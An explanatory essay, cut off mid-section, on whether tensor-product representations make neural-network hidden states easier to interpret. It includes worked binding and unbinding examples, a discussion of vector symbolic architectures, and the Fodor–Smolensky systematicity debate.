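# Whether tensor-product representations make neural networks more interpretable than ordinary hidden states

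## Hidden states, symbols and what it means to interpret a network

A tensor-product representation (TPR) encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a fraction, as one vector of numbers. It treats the object as a set of symbols in positions, and each symbol and each position has a vector. The method multiplies each symbol's vector by the vector for its position, then adds the products to get the vector for the whole object. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the scheme in 1987, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, so that neural networks, which compute with vectors, could handle the symbol structures of logic and linguistics.

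Researchers have since hoped that TPRs would also help people understand neural networks. An ordinary network stores its intermediate results in vectors that look like noise to people. A TPR is a sum of symbols in positions, which ought to be easier to read. Whether it is depends on what the ordinary vectors are like and on what an interpretation needs to do.

### Recurrent networks and their hidden states

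A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. The network's hidden state is the vector of numbers it computes between input and output.

Sentences pose a difficulty for this design because their words come one after another and their length varies. A designer could lay all the words side by side in one long input. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that this fixes a maximum length in advance, and that the same pattern shifted by two places becomes a quite different vector. His alternative, the simple recurrent network, takes one word at a time and feeds its own previous hidden state back in alongside the new word. Leaving out constants, the update is

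h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the vector for the word at step t, h_{t−1} is the hidden state after the previous word, W and U are tables of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. For "cats chase dogs", the network starts from a neutral state in which every number is 0.5. It combines that state with the vector for "cats" to get h_1, combines h_1 with the vector for "chase" to get h_2, and combines h_2 with the vector for "dogs" to get h_3. The network no longer has access to the words themselves, so anything it then does with the sentence must rely on h_3.

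Later recurrent networks, such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. A common design pairs two of these networks, an encoder that turns the input into a single hidden state and a decoder that produces the output from that state alone. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, instead compute a vector for every word or word fragment at every layer. These vectors are also hidden states and are no easier to interpret.

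The update rule does not reserve any number in the hidden state for the subject of the sentence or for the second word. Elman stressed that the network's memory "need not be literal", and one of his smallest experiments illustrates this. He trained a network with two hidden units to predict the next bit in a stream where every third bit depended on the two before it. One unit became highly active during runs of identical bits and the other when the bits alternated, whereas an engineer would probably have used one unit to store the previous bit. A person can work this out by inspecting two units, but the language models that researchers now study have states of several thousand numbers.

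In a local code, one unit stands for one entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this the most straightforward scheme, and it is easy to understand because the layout of the network mirrors the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, each item is spread over many units and each unit helps encode many items. Touretzky and Hinton, who built a rule-following system on distributed codes, conceded that such codes make symbols harder to manipulate. There are still good reasons to use them. Smolensky pointed out that a purely local code for sequences needs a separate unit for every element in every position, and most of those units are inactive at any moment. A local code also sets a fixed limit on sequence length and gives similar sequences codes that have nothing in common.

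Researchers now call the same fact polysemanticity, meaning that a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes parts of a network where an operation acts on each number in a vector separately, which makes the individual numbers special, from parts where no operation singles them out. In the second kind, which includes the main channel between a transformer's layers, one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation, so there is no particular reason to expect the 412th number in such a vector to have a meaning of its own.

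A vector can be orderly even when its individual numbers look meaningless. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with pairs of letters in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, so that CA is (3, 1) and AC is (1, 3), which is easy to read. Now suppose a network stores each pair (x, y) as (2x + y + 0.5, x − y). CA becomes (7.5, 2) and AC becomes (5.5, −2). Neither number stands for a single letter any more, but no information is lost, and another layer of the network could undo the mixing with a few weights. The hope behind TPRs is that real hidden states have an orderly structure that has been mixed in a similar way.

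### What a sum of concepts leaves out

Most current work on reading hidden states already assumes one kind of order. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept present:

h ≈ Σ_i α_i φ_i

where φ_i is the direction for concept i and α_i is how strongly that concept is present. Probes (small classifiers that read one piece of information out of a state) and sparse autoencoders (which rewrite a state as a sum of a few learned features) both lean on it. The phrase has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 5 papers that used it up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

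The hypothesis varies in strength from paper to paper. In its strong form, every feature a network uses is a direction. This has known exceptions, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. In its weak form, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody could refute this, since any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that aren't directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. In the letter-pair example, someone who counts the scrambled code and the readable one as the same representation is making a claim only about the arrangement of the points, not about the individual numbers.

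For language, a more basic defect of the plain sum is that it ignores order. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 3), for "chase" (2, 0) and for "dogs" (4, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both get the code (7, 4). Likewise, 4 − 7 gets the same code as 7 − 4, and "if P then Q" the same code as "if Q then P". If a network responds differently to "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", its states for them must differ, so a plain sum of word vectors cannot correctly describe those states.

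Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network, whether a brain or a program, has to keep track of which pieces of information belong together. A person who sees a red square and a blue circle does not mistake them for a blue square and a red circle, although both pairs have the same four features. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) includes TPRs among the mechanisms that could solve this problem in artificial networks.

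One way to distinguish the two sentences within the linear hypothesis is to replace the concept "cats" with two concepts, cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, each with its own direction. With ten thousand words and twenty grammatical positions, the network would have to learn 200,000 independent vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call the number of concepts this would take for natural language "hopelessly large". They also object that such a list fails to capture how the concepts are related. If cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are separate entries, nothing marks them as involving the same animal, and a network whose training data contained "walrus" only as a subject has no basis for a walrus-as-object vector.

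A TPR keeps the pairs but builds each one from two reusable parts, a filler (the content) and a role (the position it occupies). In "cats chase dogs" the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object; in the fraction 3/7 the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. The vector for any pair is the tensor product of its filler and role vectors, so 10,000 filler vectors and 20 role vectors, or 10,020 in total, are enough for all 200,000 pairs.

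A TPR is a sum of vectors, so it is consistent with the linear hypothesis, but it adds a rule for constructing the vector for each role-filler pair. Much of the dispute over TPRs is about whether networks follow that rule or just store a separate vector for each pair.

An element can have several possible roles. In the list 5, 2, 4, the digit 5 is the first element, the third from the end, and the element with nothing before it and a 2 after it. A role scheme is a researcher's hypothesis about which of these roles a network uses, and different schemes yield different TPRs for the same list. At one extreme, bag-of-words roles put every filler in the same role, which discards order and reduces the TPR to the plain sum.

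### Building the structure in, or fitting it afterwards

Researchers have put TPRs to two uses that bear on interpretability in different ways.

In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to the gap between continuous numbers and the discrete concepts people use in explanations. They try to narrow this gap by building symbols into a network that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. For each word, the network selects from 100 symbols and 20 roles, none of which has any meaning before training. It then binds the selected symbol and role together and passes the result to the later layers. The selection is soft, so the network can blend several symbols or roles, but a term in the training objective favours choosing one of each.

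Other researchers fit a TPR to a network after it has been trained, without changing the network. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) start with a recurrent network trained in the ordinary way, with no tensor products built in. They collect its hidden states, choose a role scheme, and train a separate model in the form of a TPR to approximate those states as closely as possible. McCoy and colleagues (2026) apply the method to large language models. They say the method aims to describe the structure of the finished state, not how the network arrives at it.

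A network with a built-in TPR has states of the right form by construction, but researchers still have to work out what its symbols and roles have come to mean. When researchers instead fit a TPR to an ordinary network, they name the symbols and roles themselves ("cats", "subject"), but the network may not organise its states that way. Evidence from one setting therefore does not carry over easily to the other.

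### Five meanings of "more interpretable"

Researchers have proposed several standards for interpretability. Zhang and McCoy want an account of hidden states to be precise enough that one can construct the states from an equation without running the network. They also want it to be explanatory, meaning that it accounts for the ways people have managed to read and edit those states. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability claims in general: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to humans. For TPRs, it is useful to ask five separate questions, since a decomposition can do well on one and badly on another.

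Smolensky observed that a unit in a TPR is readily interpretable only if the filler and role behind it are, so the tensor product doesn't itself give the parts meaning. Suppose somebody labels a learned role "determiner" (a word like "the" or "an"). The label would be a poor one if the model assigned that role to many words that aren't determiners, or gave many determiners a different role. Two people should also arrive at the same label independently, and a second training run should produce a similar role.

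A different criterion is whether the network still behaves correctly when the decomposition replaces its hidden state. The researcher removes the encoder, gives the decoder vectors computed from the TPR equation, and measures how often the output is still correct, which is called the substitution accuracy. This is more informative than the numerical distance between the two vectors, because the decoder may be sensitive to a small error and unaffected by a large one. However, the test is one-sided, since a decomposition that contains everything in the state will pass even if it also contains distinctions that the network never makes.

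The third question is whether editing a state changes the network's behavior as the description predicts. If the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" contains a part for "clever" in the role of subject adjective, then subtracting that part and adding one for "clever" as object adjective should make the network behave as if the lawyer were the clever one, and should change nothing else. This test matters because, as Lee and colleagues stress, information can be readable from a state without the network using it.

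Another test uses new combinations of fillers and roles. A researcher can fit the TPR on sentences in which "scientist" never appears as a subject, then try it on sentences where it does. If the network builds its states from shared fillers and roles, the vectors for "scientist" and "subject", each learned from other pairs, should combine correctly. If the network stores every pair as a separate item, the fitted TPR has no basis for predicting the new one. Of the five tests, this one most directly targets the difference between a TPR and a long list of pairs.

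Finally, we should ask whether the decomposition tells people more than a simpler analysis of the ordinary hidden state would, since the alternative is seldom a raw list of numbers. For interpretability methods in general, Barez and colleagues recommend baselines such as random directions, single neurons, the main axes of variation in the data, and probes where labels exist. They also suggest having people predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen, and comparing the accuracy of those who were given the explanation with that of those who were not.

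## How a tensor-product representation stores and returns symbols

All five questions depend on the arithmetic that builds a TPR and takes it apart. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out this arithmetic in full and proved when it returns the right symbols and when it returns a mixture of them.

### Binding

The construction starts by listing which filler occupies which role. The string "aba" becomes three pairs: a in position 1, b in position 2 and a in position 3. The pairs can come in any order because the roles record the order of the letters.

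The designer then chooses a vector for every filler and every role. For two words and two positions, these could be

cat = (1, 2), dog = (3, 1), r1 = (1, 0), r2 = (1, 1)

where r1 is the role of the first word and r2 the role of the second. Binding multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. The result is the tensor product f ⊗ r, a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. (For two vectors it is the same as the outer product.) Written row by row,

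cat ⊗ r1 = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

dog ⊗ r2 = [[3, 3], [1, 1]]

The last step adds the matrices cell by cell, so "cat dog" gets the code [[4, 3], [3, 1]]. For "dog cat" the same steps give [[3, 0], [1, 0]] + [[1, 1], [2, 2]] = [[4, 1], [3, 2]]. The two orders have different codes, whereas the plain sum of the fillers is (4, 3) for both. In general, the TPR for a structure with fillers f_i in roles r_i is

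T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

In Smolensky's networks each cell of the matrix is a unit, and its activity is the product of one filler unit's activity and one role unit's activity. The 4 in the top left corner is the sum of a 1 from "cat" and a 3 from "dog", so nobody could read the string off that unit alone. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code for "cat dog" would be [[1, 3], [2, 1]], with "cat" in the left column and "dog" in the right. Each position would then have its own slot, as in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English and had a separate pool of units for each of the seven letters in its input. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data, including slots, were special cases of TPRs.

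### Unbinding

To find out which word comes first, one needs an unbinding vector u1 whose dot product with r1 is 1 and whose dot product with r2 is 0. (A dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results.) The only vector that meets both conditions here is u1 = (1, −1). For the second position it is u2 = (0, 1). A full set of unbinding vectors satisfies

r_i · u_j = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

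Multiplying the TPR by u_j then removes every filler except the one in role j:

T u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

For "cat dog", multiplying the rows of [[4, 3], [3, 1]] by u1 gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, or (1, 2), the vector for "cat". Multiplying by u2 gives (3, 1), the vector for "dog". For "dog cat", u1 returns (3, 1) and u2 returns (1, 2). The unbinding vectors depend only on the roles, so the same u1 would also return a word the designer added to the vocabulary later.

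Unbinding returns a vector, which still has to be looked up in a list of known fillers. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) points out that symbolic memory systems rely on this lookup even when their unbinding is exact.

Unbinding can also recover a word's role from the word. The vector (−0.2, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "dog". Taking its dot product with each column of the "cat dog" matrix gives (1, 0), which is r1, so "cat" is the first word. If a word occurs twice, the result is the sum of its role vectors.

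Exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the calculation Zhang and McCoy describe, the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, and the rows of its inverse are the unbinding vectors. The roles can be independent only if each role vector has at least as many numbers as there are roles. If the designer adds a third position with r3 = (0, 1), which equals r2 − r1, "cat dog cat" has the code [[4, 4], [3, 3]]. Unbinding with u1 gives (0, 0), which is cat minus cat, and unbinding with u2 gives (4, 3), which is dog plus cat. No other u1 would help, because any vector with a dot product of 1 with r1 and 0 with r2 has a dot product of −1 with r3.

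Even with well-chosen vectors, a representation is ambiguous if different structures produce the same pairs of symbols and roles. Smolensky considered a code that holds two strings at once, "ab" and "cd". If the roles are positions, a and c are in first place and b and d are in second, which is also true of "ad" and "cb". Using each letter's right-hand neighbour as its role removes this confusion, but roles based on neighbours cause others. If a letter's role consists of the letters on both sides of it, "aaa" and "aaaa" produce the same set of pairs.

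### Crosstalk

A simpler way to read a TPR is to multiply it by the role vector itself, without calculating unbinding vectors. When roles overlap, this returns a mixture of symbols. Multiplying the "cat dog" matrix by r1 gives (4, 3), which is cat plus dog. The "dog cat" matrix gives the same result, so the order of the words is lost. Multiplying the "cat dog" matrix by r2 gives (7, 4), which is cat plus twice dog.

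Engineers call this crosstalk. Smolensky measured it as the intrusion of role j into role i, the weight of the wrong filler relative to the right one:

(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i)

In the example, the second word intrudes on the first position with a weight of 1, and the first word intrudes on the second position with a weight of 1/2. Both weights are 0 when the role vectors are at right angles, and each role vector can then be rescaled to serve as its own unbinding vector.

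The same matrix gave (4, 3) when read with r1 and exactly "cat" when read with u1. The matrix did store the order, and the mixture came from reading it with r1. An analyst who used the wrong vectors on a real network could therefore conclude that it had not stored word order when it had.

When there are more roles than dimensions, some crosstalk is unavoidable, but it can be small. Smolensky calculated that for random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, the average size of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). For N = 100 this is 0.08, and with about 13 fillers the intrusions add up to the strength of the correct filler. He considered the estimate conservative because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Recall therefore worsens gradually as strings grow longer, whereas a network with seven slots cannot store an eighth letter at all.

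### Hiding the structure with a linear transformation

The hidden states of real networks are vectors, so a matrix has to become a vector before anyone can compare the two. The usual method writes out the rows one after another. "Cat dog" becomes (4, 3, 3, 1) and "dog cat" becomes (4, 1, 3, 2). Now replace each number with the running total up to that point:

cat dog: (4, 7, 10, 11)

dog cat: (4, 5, 8, 10)

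As with the scrambled letter pairs earlier, the order is hard to see but no information is lost, since subtracting each number from the next one restores the original code. A later layer could skip that step and compute the words directly from the hidden state (h1, h2, h3, h4). The first word is always (2h1 − h2, 2h3 − h2 − h4) and the second (h2 − h1, h4 − h3).

Running totals are one example of a linear transformation, which multiplies a vector by a matrix W. Adding a constant vector b gives the form that researchers fit to trained networks, the linearly transformed TPR:

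h = W vec(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where vec stands for writing the matrix out as a vector. Smolensky's proposal did not include W. McCoy and colleagues added it in 2018 and found that their approximations needed it. In their 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues give two reasons. One is size: if a network's hidden state has 127 numbers, a prime, then a plain TPR of that size would need filler or role vectors with only one number each. The other is that two codes can have the same organisation while one is a shuffled, rotated or stretched version of the other. They compare this to measuring height in metres or in feet.

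The comparison holds for a readout that computes weighted sums. For whole networks, Smolensky argued that those with slots and those with overlapping roles behave equivalently if every unit only adds up its inputs. Even then, damage affects them differently and they don't learn the same things. Nonlinear units break the equivalence, and nearly every modern network has them.

For any choice of W and b, changing the first word from "cat" to "dog" shifts the hidden state by the same amount whatever the second word is. This follows because the codes for "cat dog" and "dog cat" have the same sum as the codes for "cat cat" and "dog dog". In the example, both sums are [[8, 4], [6, 3]], which become (8, 12, 18, 21) after the running totals. Smolensky treated this constant shift as a limitation because a purely linear memory cannot associate the four strings with four arbitrary outputs. It is useful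 for someone studying a trained network because they can test whether the network's states show it.

That is also the only prediction in such a small example. The two filler vectors are linearly independent, and so are the two role vectors, so a suitable W can map the four filler-role pairs to any four vectors, which amounts to a lookup table of pairs. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted TPR can become such a table. A fit is evidence of shared parts only when there are more fillers or roles than their vectors have dimensions, or when a researcher tests it on pairs left out of the fitting. The same hidden states can also be divided among fillers, roles and W in more than one way.

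Some transformations destroy information. A W that kept only the left column of the matrix would turn both strings into (4, 3). In practice W often has to shrink the code considerably. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and the network's hidden state has 256 numbers, so many different matrices lead to the same state. They recover an approximate TPR with a regularised pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that gives less weight to the directions W has nearly erased. They report that this often works but that they have no principled explanation for why. When the matrix and the hidden state each had 400 numbers, inverting W recovered the TPR from the fitted model's output but not from the network's own hidden states, even though the output and the hidden states were closely correlated. Researchers therefore have to check whether recovery works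 on a trained network, even though it follows from algebra in the running-totals example.

### Trees and the cost of depth

Sentences, formulas and programs have parts inside parts. A TPR can represent them because a filler or a role can itself be a structure. Take "cats chase dogs" as a tree with "cats" on the left branch and "chase dogs" on the right branch, which splits again. The role of "dogs" is "right branch of the right branch", and its vector can be the tensor product of two steps:

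dogs ⊗ right ⊗ right

This is a three-way array of numbers. Each further level of the tree adds another step, and so another factor.

Smolensky showed that the basic operations on trees then become linear. One linear transformation extracts the left branch by removing the first "left" from the path of every word on that branch and sending everything on the right branch to zero. It extracts the whole subtree at once, however many words the subtree contains. Joining two trees under a new root is also linear. He stressed that these are mathematical relations between patterns of activity, and that a network need not carry them out one at a time as a computer program would.

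The array grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. If every filler and step has d numbers, the array for a tree of depth k has on the order of d^k numbers. Pence and colleagues calculate that a depth of 5 with d = 128 takes about thirty billion. That figure assumes 128 numbers for every step, but two are enough to keep "left" and "right" independent. A 128-number filler five steps down would then need 128 × 2^5 = 4,096 numbers, and each further level would still double the total. Smolensky listed the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units among the problems he had not solved.

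### Vector symbolic architectures

Other researchers reduced the size of the representation by compressing the matrix. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the outer product as something of a cheat, since it combines two vectors of length n into n × n numbers. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of codes that, like TPRs, bind fillers to roles and add the results, but they store each binding as a vector of length n.

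Holographic reduced representations, an early member of the family, bind with circular convolution. According to *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), this adds up the diagonals of the outer-product matrix, wrapping around at the edges. For "cat dog", the matrix [[4, 3], [3, 1]] has the diagonals 4 + 1 and 3 + 3, which give (5, 6). Other members multiply the filler and the role number by number. According to *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020), this keeps only the main diagonal. Adding up and discarding cells are both linear transformations of the matrix, so each of these codes is a linearly transformed TPR with its own W.

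| Code | "cat dog" | "dog cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of fillers | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| TPR, written out by rows | (4, 3, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 3, 2) |
| Running totals | (4, 7, 10, 11) | (4, 5, 8, 10) |
| Circular convolution | (5, 6) | (6, 4) |
| Number-by-number product | (4, 1) | (4, 2) |

The short codes still distinguish the two orders, but they no longer allow exact unbinding for arbitrary fillers. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, proves that the tensor product is the most compressed code of this general type that allows it. With the shorter codes, unbinding returns the filler plus noise from everything else in the sum, so the system picks the known symbol nearest to the result. Pence and colleagues estimate that after 1,000 bindings in a vector of 128 numbers, the signal is about 0.36 times as strong as the noise.

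McCoy and colleagues (2026) state that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs, given suitable fillers, roles and W. A network that used circular convolution would therefore yield as good a fit as one that used full tensor products. They don't consider this a problem, because their hypothesis concerns what the whole family has in common, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding the products. But a good fit doesn't show which kind of binding the network uses, so it also doesn't show whether the network can recover its symbols exactly or only approximately.

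### Smolensky's suggestion about trained networks

Smolensky designed TPRs for people who build networks by hand, but he also discussed networks that learn their own codes. Some of his colleagues thought his analysis was unnecessary because they expected a network with the right learning rule to find a way to represent sentences, just as a child does. He replied that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough. Even if they became powerful enough, he said, people would still have to explain how the network did it, and this would probably require "the kind of analysis begun in this paper". As evidence, he noted that merely observing brains had explained little about how they compute, and that the same was true of artificial networks trained on much simpler tasks than language.

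McCoy and colleagues quote this passage and conclude that the time Smolensky had in mind has come. They take it to raise the possibility that networks might learn TPRs on their own. In the passage, however, Smolensky discusses only the tools an explanation would need and does not predict what researchers would find with them. There is also reason to doubt that networks learn TPRs on their own, because Smolensky's networks contain special units that multiply a filler's activity by a role's activity, while most trained networks have no tensor product among their operations. If their hidden states nevertheless have this form, the networks must produce it in some other way.

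## The argument that filler-role parts are only names for the same vector

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. For instance, (4, 7) is (1, 2) plus (3, 5), and it is also (4, 0) plus (0, 7). When a researcher writes a hidden state as a sum of filler-role pairs, a sceptic can therefore accept the arithmetic and still deny that the pairs are parts of the network. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this in the late 1980s and the 1990s, long before anyone fitted a TPR to a trained network. Their dispute was about minds, but the mathematical form of the objection also applies to fitted TPRs.

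### Constituents and labels

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain thought unless they implemented a system of symbols. They started from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements. They called a system Classical if it builds complex representations out of constituents and its processes respond to that structure. One such process takes any expression of the form P&Q and writes down P, whether P and Q are single letters or long formulas.

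Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from A&B. The Classical machine has "A&B" on a tape, and the "A" it needs is part of that expression. In the network, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The second node is not part of the first, even though its label is part of the first node's label. Changing the labels would not affect how the network runs, because the labels are "not part of the causal structure of the machine". For real symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn required that the symbols' physical counterparts, and the relations between them, cause the system's behavior.

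Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a network that stores "John loves Mary" as a set of three features: John-subject, loves and Mary-object. TPRs are supposed to replace this kind of scheme, which needs a separate entry for every filler-role pair. They objected that Mary-object and Mary-subject have nothing in common except their spelling. The scheme also fails when there are two clauses, since "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A designer could add features for being the one who loves Mary, being the one who hates Sally and so on, but would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a designer who instead gave the features an internal structure would be conceding the argument.

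A TPR whose only roles are subject, verb and object has the same problem when a sentence has two clauses, because the sum does not record which subject goes with which verb. Smolensky's roles for trees avoid this by making "subject of the left clause" and "subject of the right clause" different roles, both of which contain the vector for "subject".

### Tensor products as a reply

Smolensky wrote that his work on TPRs "began as a response to this attack". In a TPR, the vector for "Mary" is the same whether Mary loves or is loved, so the two sentences share that vector. But unlike symbols on a tape, the vectors can be spread out so that every unit helps represent every constituent.

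In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) put a dilemma to Smolensky. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of cognition, and if they explain it through processes that are sensitive to constituents, they merely implement a Classical system. Smolensky hoped that distributed constituents would let him avoid both conclusions.

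Fodor and McLaughlin argue against this from a definition that Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought* (1997). One expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where a token is a physical occurrence. Anyone who writes "cat dog" on a tape, for example, has also written "cat". With the vectors used earlier, the TPR for "cat dog" is [[4, 3], [3, 1]], and the matrix for "cat" in first position is [[1, 0], [2, 0]]. All four units have different activities in the two matrices. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that a TPR can represent a structure without having one. They added that constituents that do not occur cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them.

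Smolensky wanted the processing of a sentence to consist of many units satisfying many soft constraints at once, and he thought that rules about symbols could only approximate this. He wrote that a network that only ran a symbolic program would be just as brittle as the program. But he also thought that the information in the network often has a useful symbolic description, which theorists should take seriously. He compared this to quantum physics, where discrete kinds of particle, with symmetries described by group theory, exist in continuous state spaces.

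The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended networks in 1990 by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains words. In functional compositionality, reliable processes build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, but the whole need not contain them. TPRs with independent roles are functionally compositional. So is a network by Jordan Pollack, described by Aydede, that learns to compress the vectors for "A", "&" and "B" into a hidden state a third of their combined length and then reproduce all three. That state can be fed back into the network as part of a longer formula. Van Gelder held that only concatenative systems are Classical, so a network could have compositional representations without implementing the theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended.

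Fodor's 1997 paper, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was subtitled "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work". In the same year, McLaughlin offered what he called a partial reply to a sixty-seven-page paper in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. According to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a post on a philosophy blog, Smolensky later said that the exchange had ended without either side persuading the other.

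### Whether an absent part can be a cause

Fodor and McLaughlin are right that TPR constituents do not meet their definition, but their further claim that these constituents therefore cannot cause anything is weaker. Aydede observes that they never argue for this claim and seem to regard it as obvious. He reads it as a claim about physical rather than logical possibility, and concludes that nobody yet knew whether it was true.

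The running-totals code from the previous section gives a small test. In that code the four possible strings have these hidden states:

| String | Hidden state | 2h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat dog | (4, 7, 10, 11) | 1 |
| cat cat | (2, 3, 7, 9) | 1 |
| dog cat | (4, 5, 8, 10) | 3 |
| dog dog | (6, 9, 11, 12) | 3 |

A unit in the next layer that computes 2h1 − h2 has an activity of 1 whenever the first word is "cat" and 3 whenever it is "dog". The unit responds only to the first word, even though the state contains no token of "cat".

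A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that only the four numbers cause anything, and that "the first word is cat" is shorthand for a fact about them. But the same is true of a computer, where only the voltages cause anything and "A&B is on the tape" is shorthand for a fact about them. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves insist that the world has causal structure at many levels, so they cannot easily accept the shorthand for the computer and reject it for the vector.

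The example does depend on the weights of the next layer. Another network could have the same four hidden states but a next layer that never separates the first word from the second. The sum of pairs would still describe the state accurately, but it would play no part in what the network did next. So whether the constituents are causes has to be tested for each network, by changing one of them in the hidden state and observing the output.

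Aydede also rejects van Gelder's claim that Classical systems must be concatenative. He sets out the rules of a simple logic without choosing a notation. Different inputs to a rule must give different outputs, and there must be a procedure for recovering the inputs. Writing symbols side by side is one of many ways to meet these conditions. A TPR with independent fillers and roles also meets them, since unbinding recovers the parts. The faulty code from the previous section, in which r3 equals r2 − r1, does not meet them because it encodes both "cat dog cat" and "dog cat dog" as [[4, 4], [3, 3]]. Aydede concludes that networks that really satisfied both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions would be a new kind of Classical system. By contrast, Guarini uses TPRs in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* to argue that networks can account for systematicity of representation without implementing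 a Classical architecture.

Both camps accept that processing must respond to the constituents. This is the condition that matters for interpreting a network, and it makes little difference whether the representation is called "Classical".

### Many sets of fillers and roles give the same hidden states

The mathematical form of the objection starts from the equation for a linearly transformed TPR:

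h = W vec(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Take any invertible matrix A and multiply every filler vector by it. Take another invertible matrix B and multiply every role vector by that. Tensor products obey the rule

vec(Af ⊗ Br) = (A ⊗ B) vec(f ⊗ r)

where A ⊗ B is the large matrix that contains every product of a number in A and a number in B. If W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹ now replaces W, the two changes cancel:

W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹ (A ⊗ B) vec(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b = h

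The new fillers and roles give exactly the same hidden states as the old ones, so no amount of data about hidden states could be evidence for the old set over the new.

In the running example, cat = (1, 2) and dog = (3, 1), which have a dot product of 5. The matrix A = [[−0.2, 0.6], [0.4, −0.2]] turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a dot product of 0. A researcher might conclude from the first pair that the network treats cats and dogs as similar, and from the second that it treats them as unrelated. Either conclusion would only reflect which pair the fitting procedure happened to produce. Distances and angles between fitted filler vectors, or between fitted role vectors, therefore mean nothing by themselves.

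Some facts survive the change. If one filler vector is the sum of two others, it remains so after multiplication by A. The contribution of a whole pair, W vec(f ⊗ r), also stays the same, but the hidden states don't uniquely determine it. If every string has exactly two words, one could add the same vector to all the first-word contributions and subtract it from all the second-word contributions without changing any total. The hidden states do determine the constant shift that a swap causes. In the running-totals code, replacing "dog" with "cat" in first position shifts the hidden state by (−2, −2, −1, −1), and every TPR that fits those states exactly must give the same shift.

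### How a TPR becomes a lookup table

A particular choice of A and B exposes a more serious problem. A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A above already makes the two fillers one-hot, and B = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] does the same for the roles. The tensor product of two one-hot vectors is a matrix with a single 1, in the cell for that filler and that role. When W multiplies it, the result is one column of W. In the running example the new W has these four columns:

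| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 3, 3) | (1, 2, 4, 6) |
| dog | (3, 3, 4, 4) | (3, 6, 7, 8) |

The state for "cat dog" is (1, 1, 3, 3) + (3, 6, 7, 8) = (4, 7, 10, 11), as before. In general, with n fillers and m roles, W has nm columns, and each column can hold an arbitrary vector g for its pair:

h = Σ_i g(filler i, role i) + b

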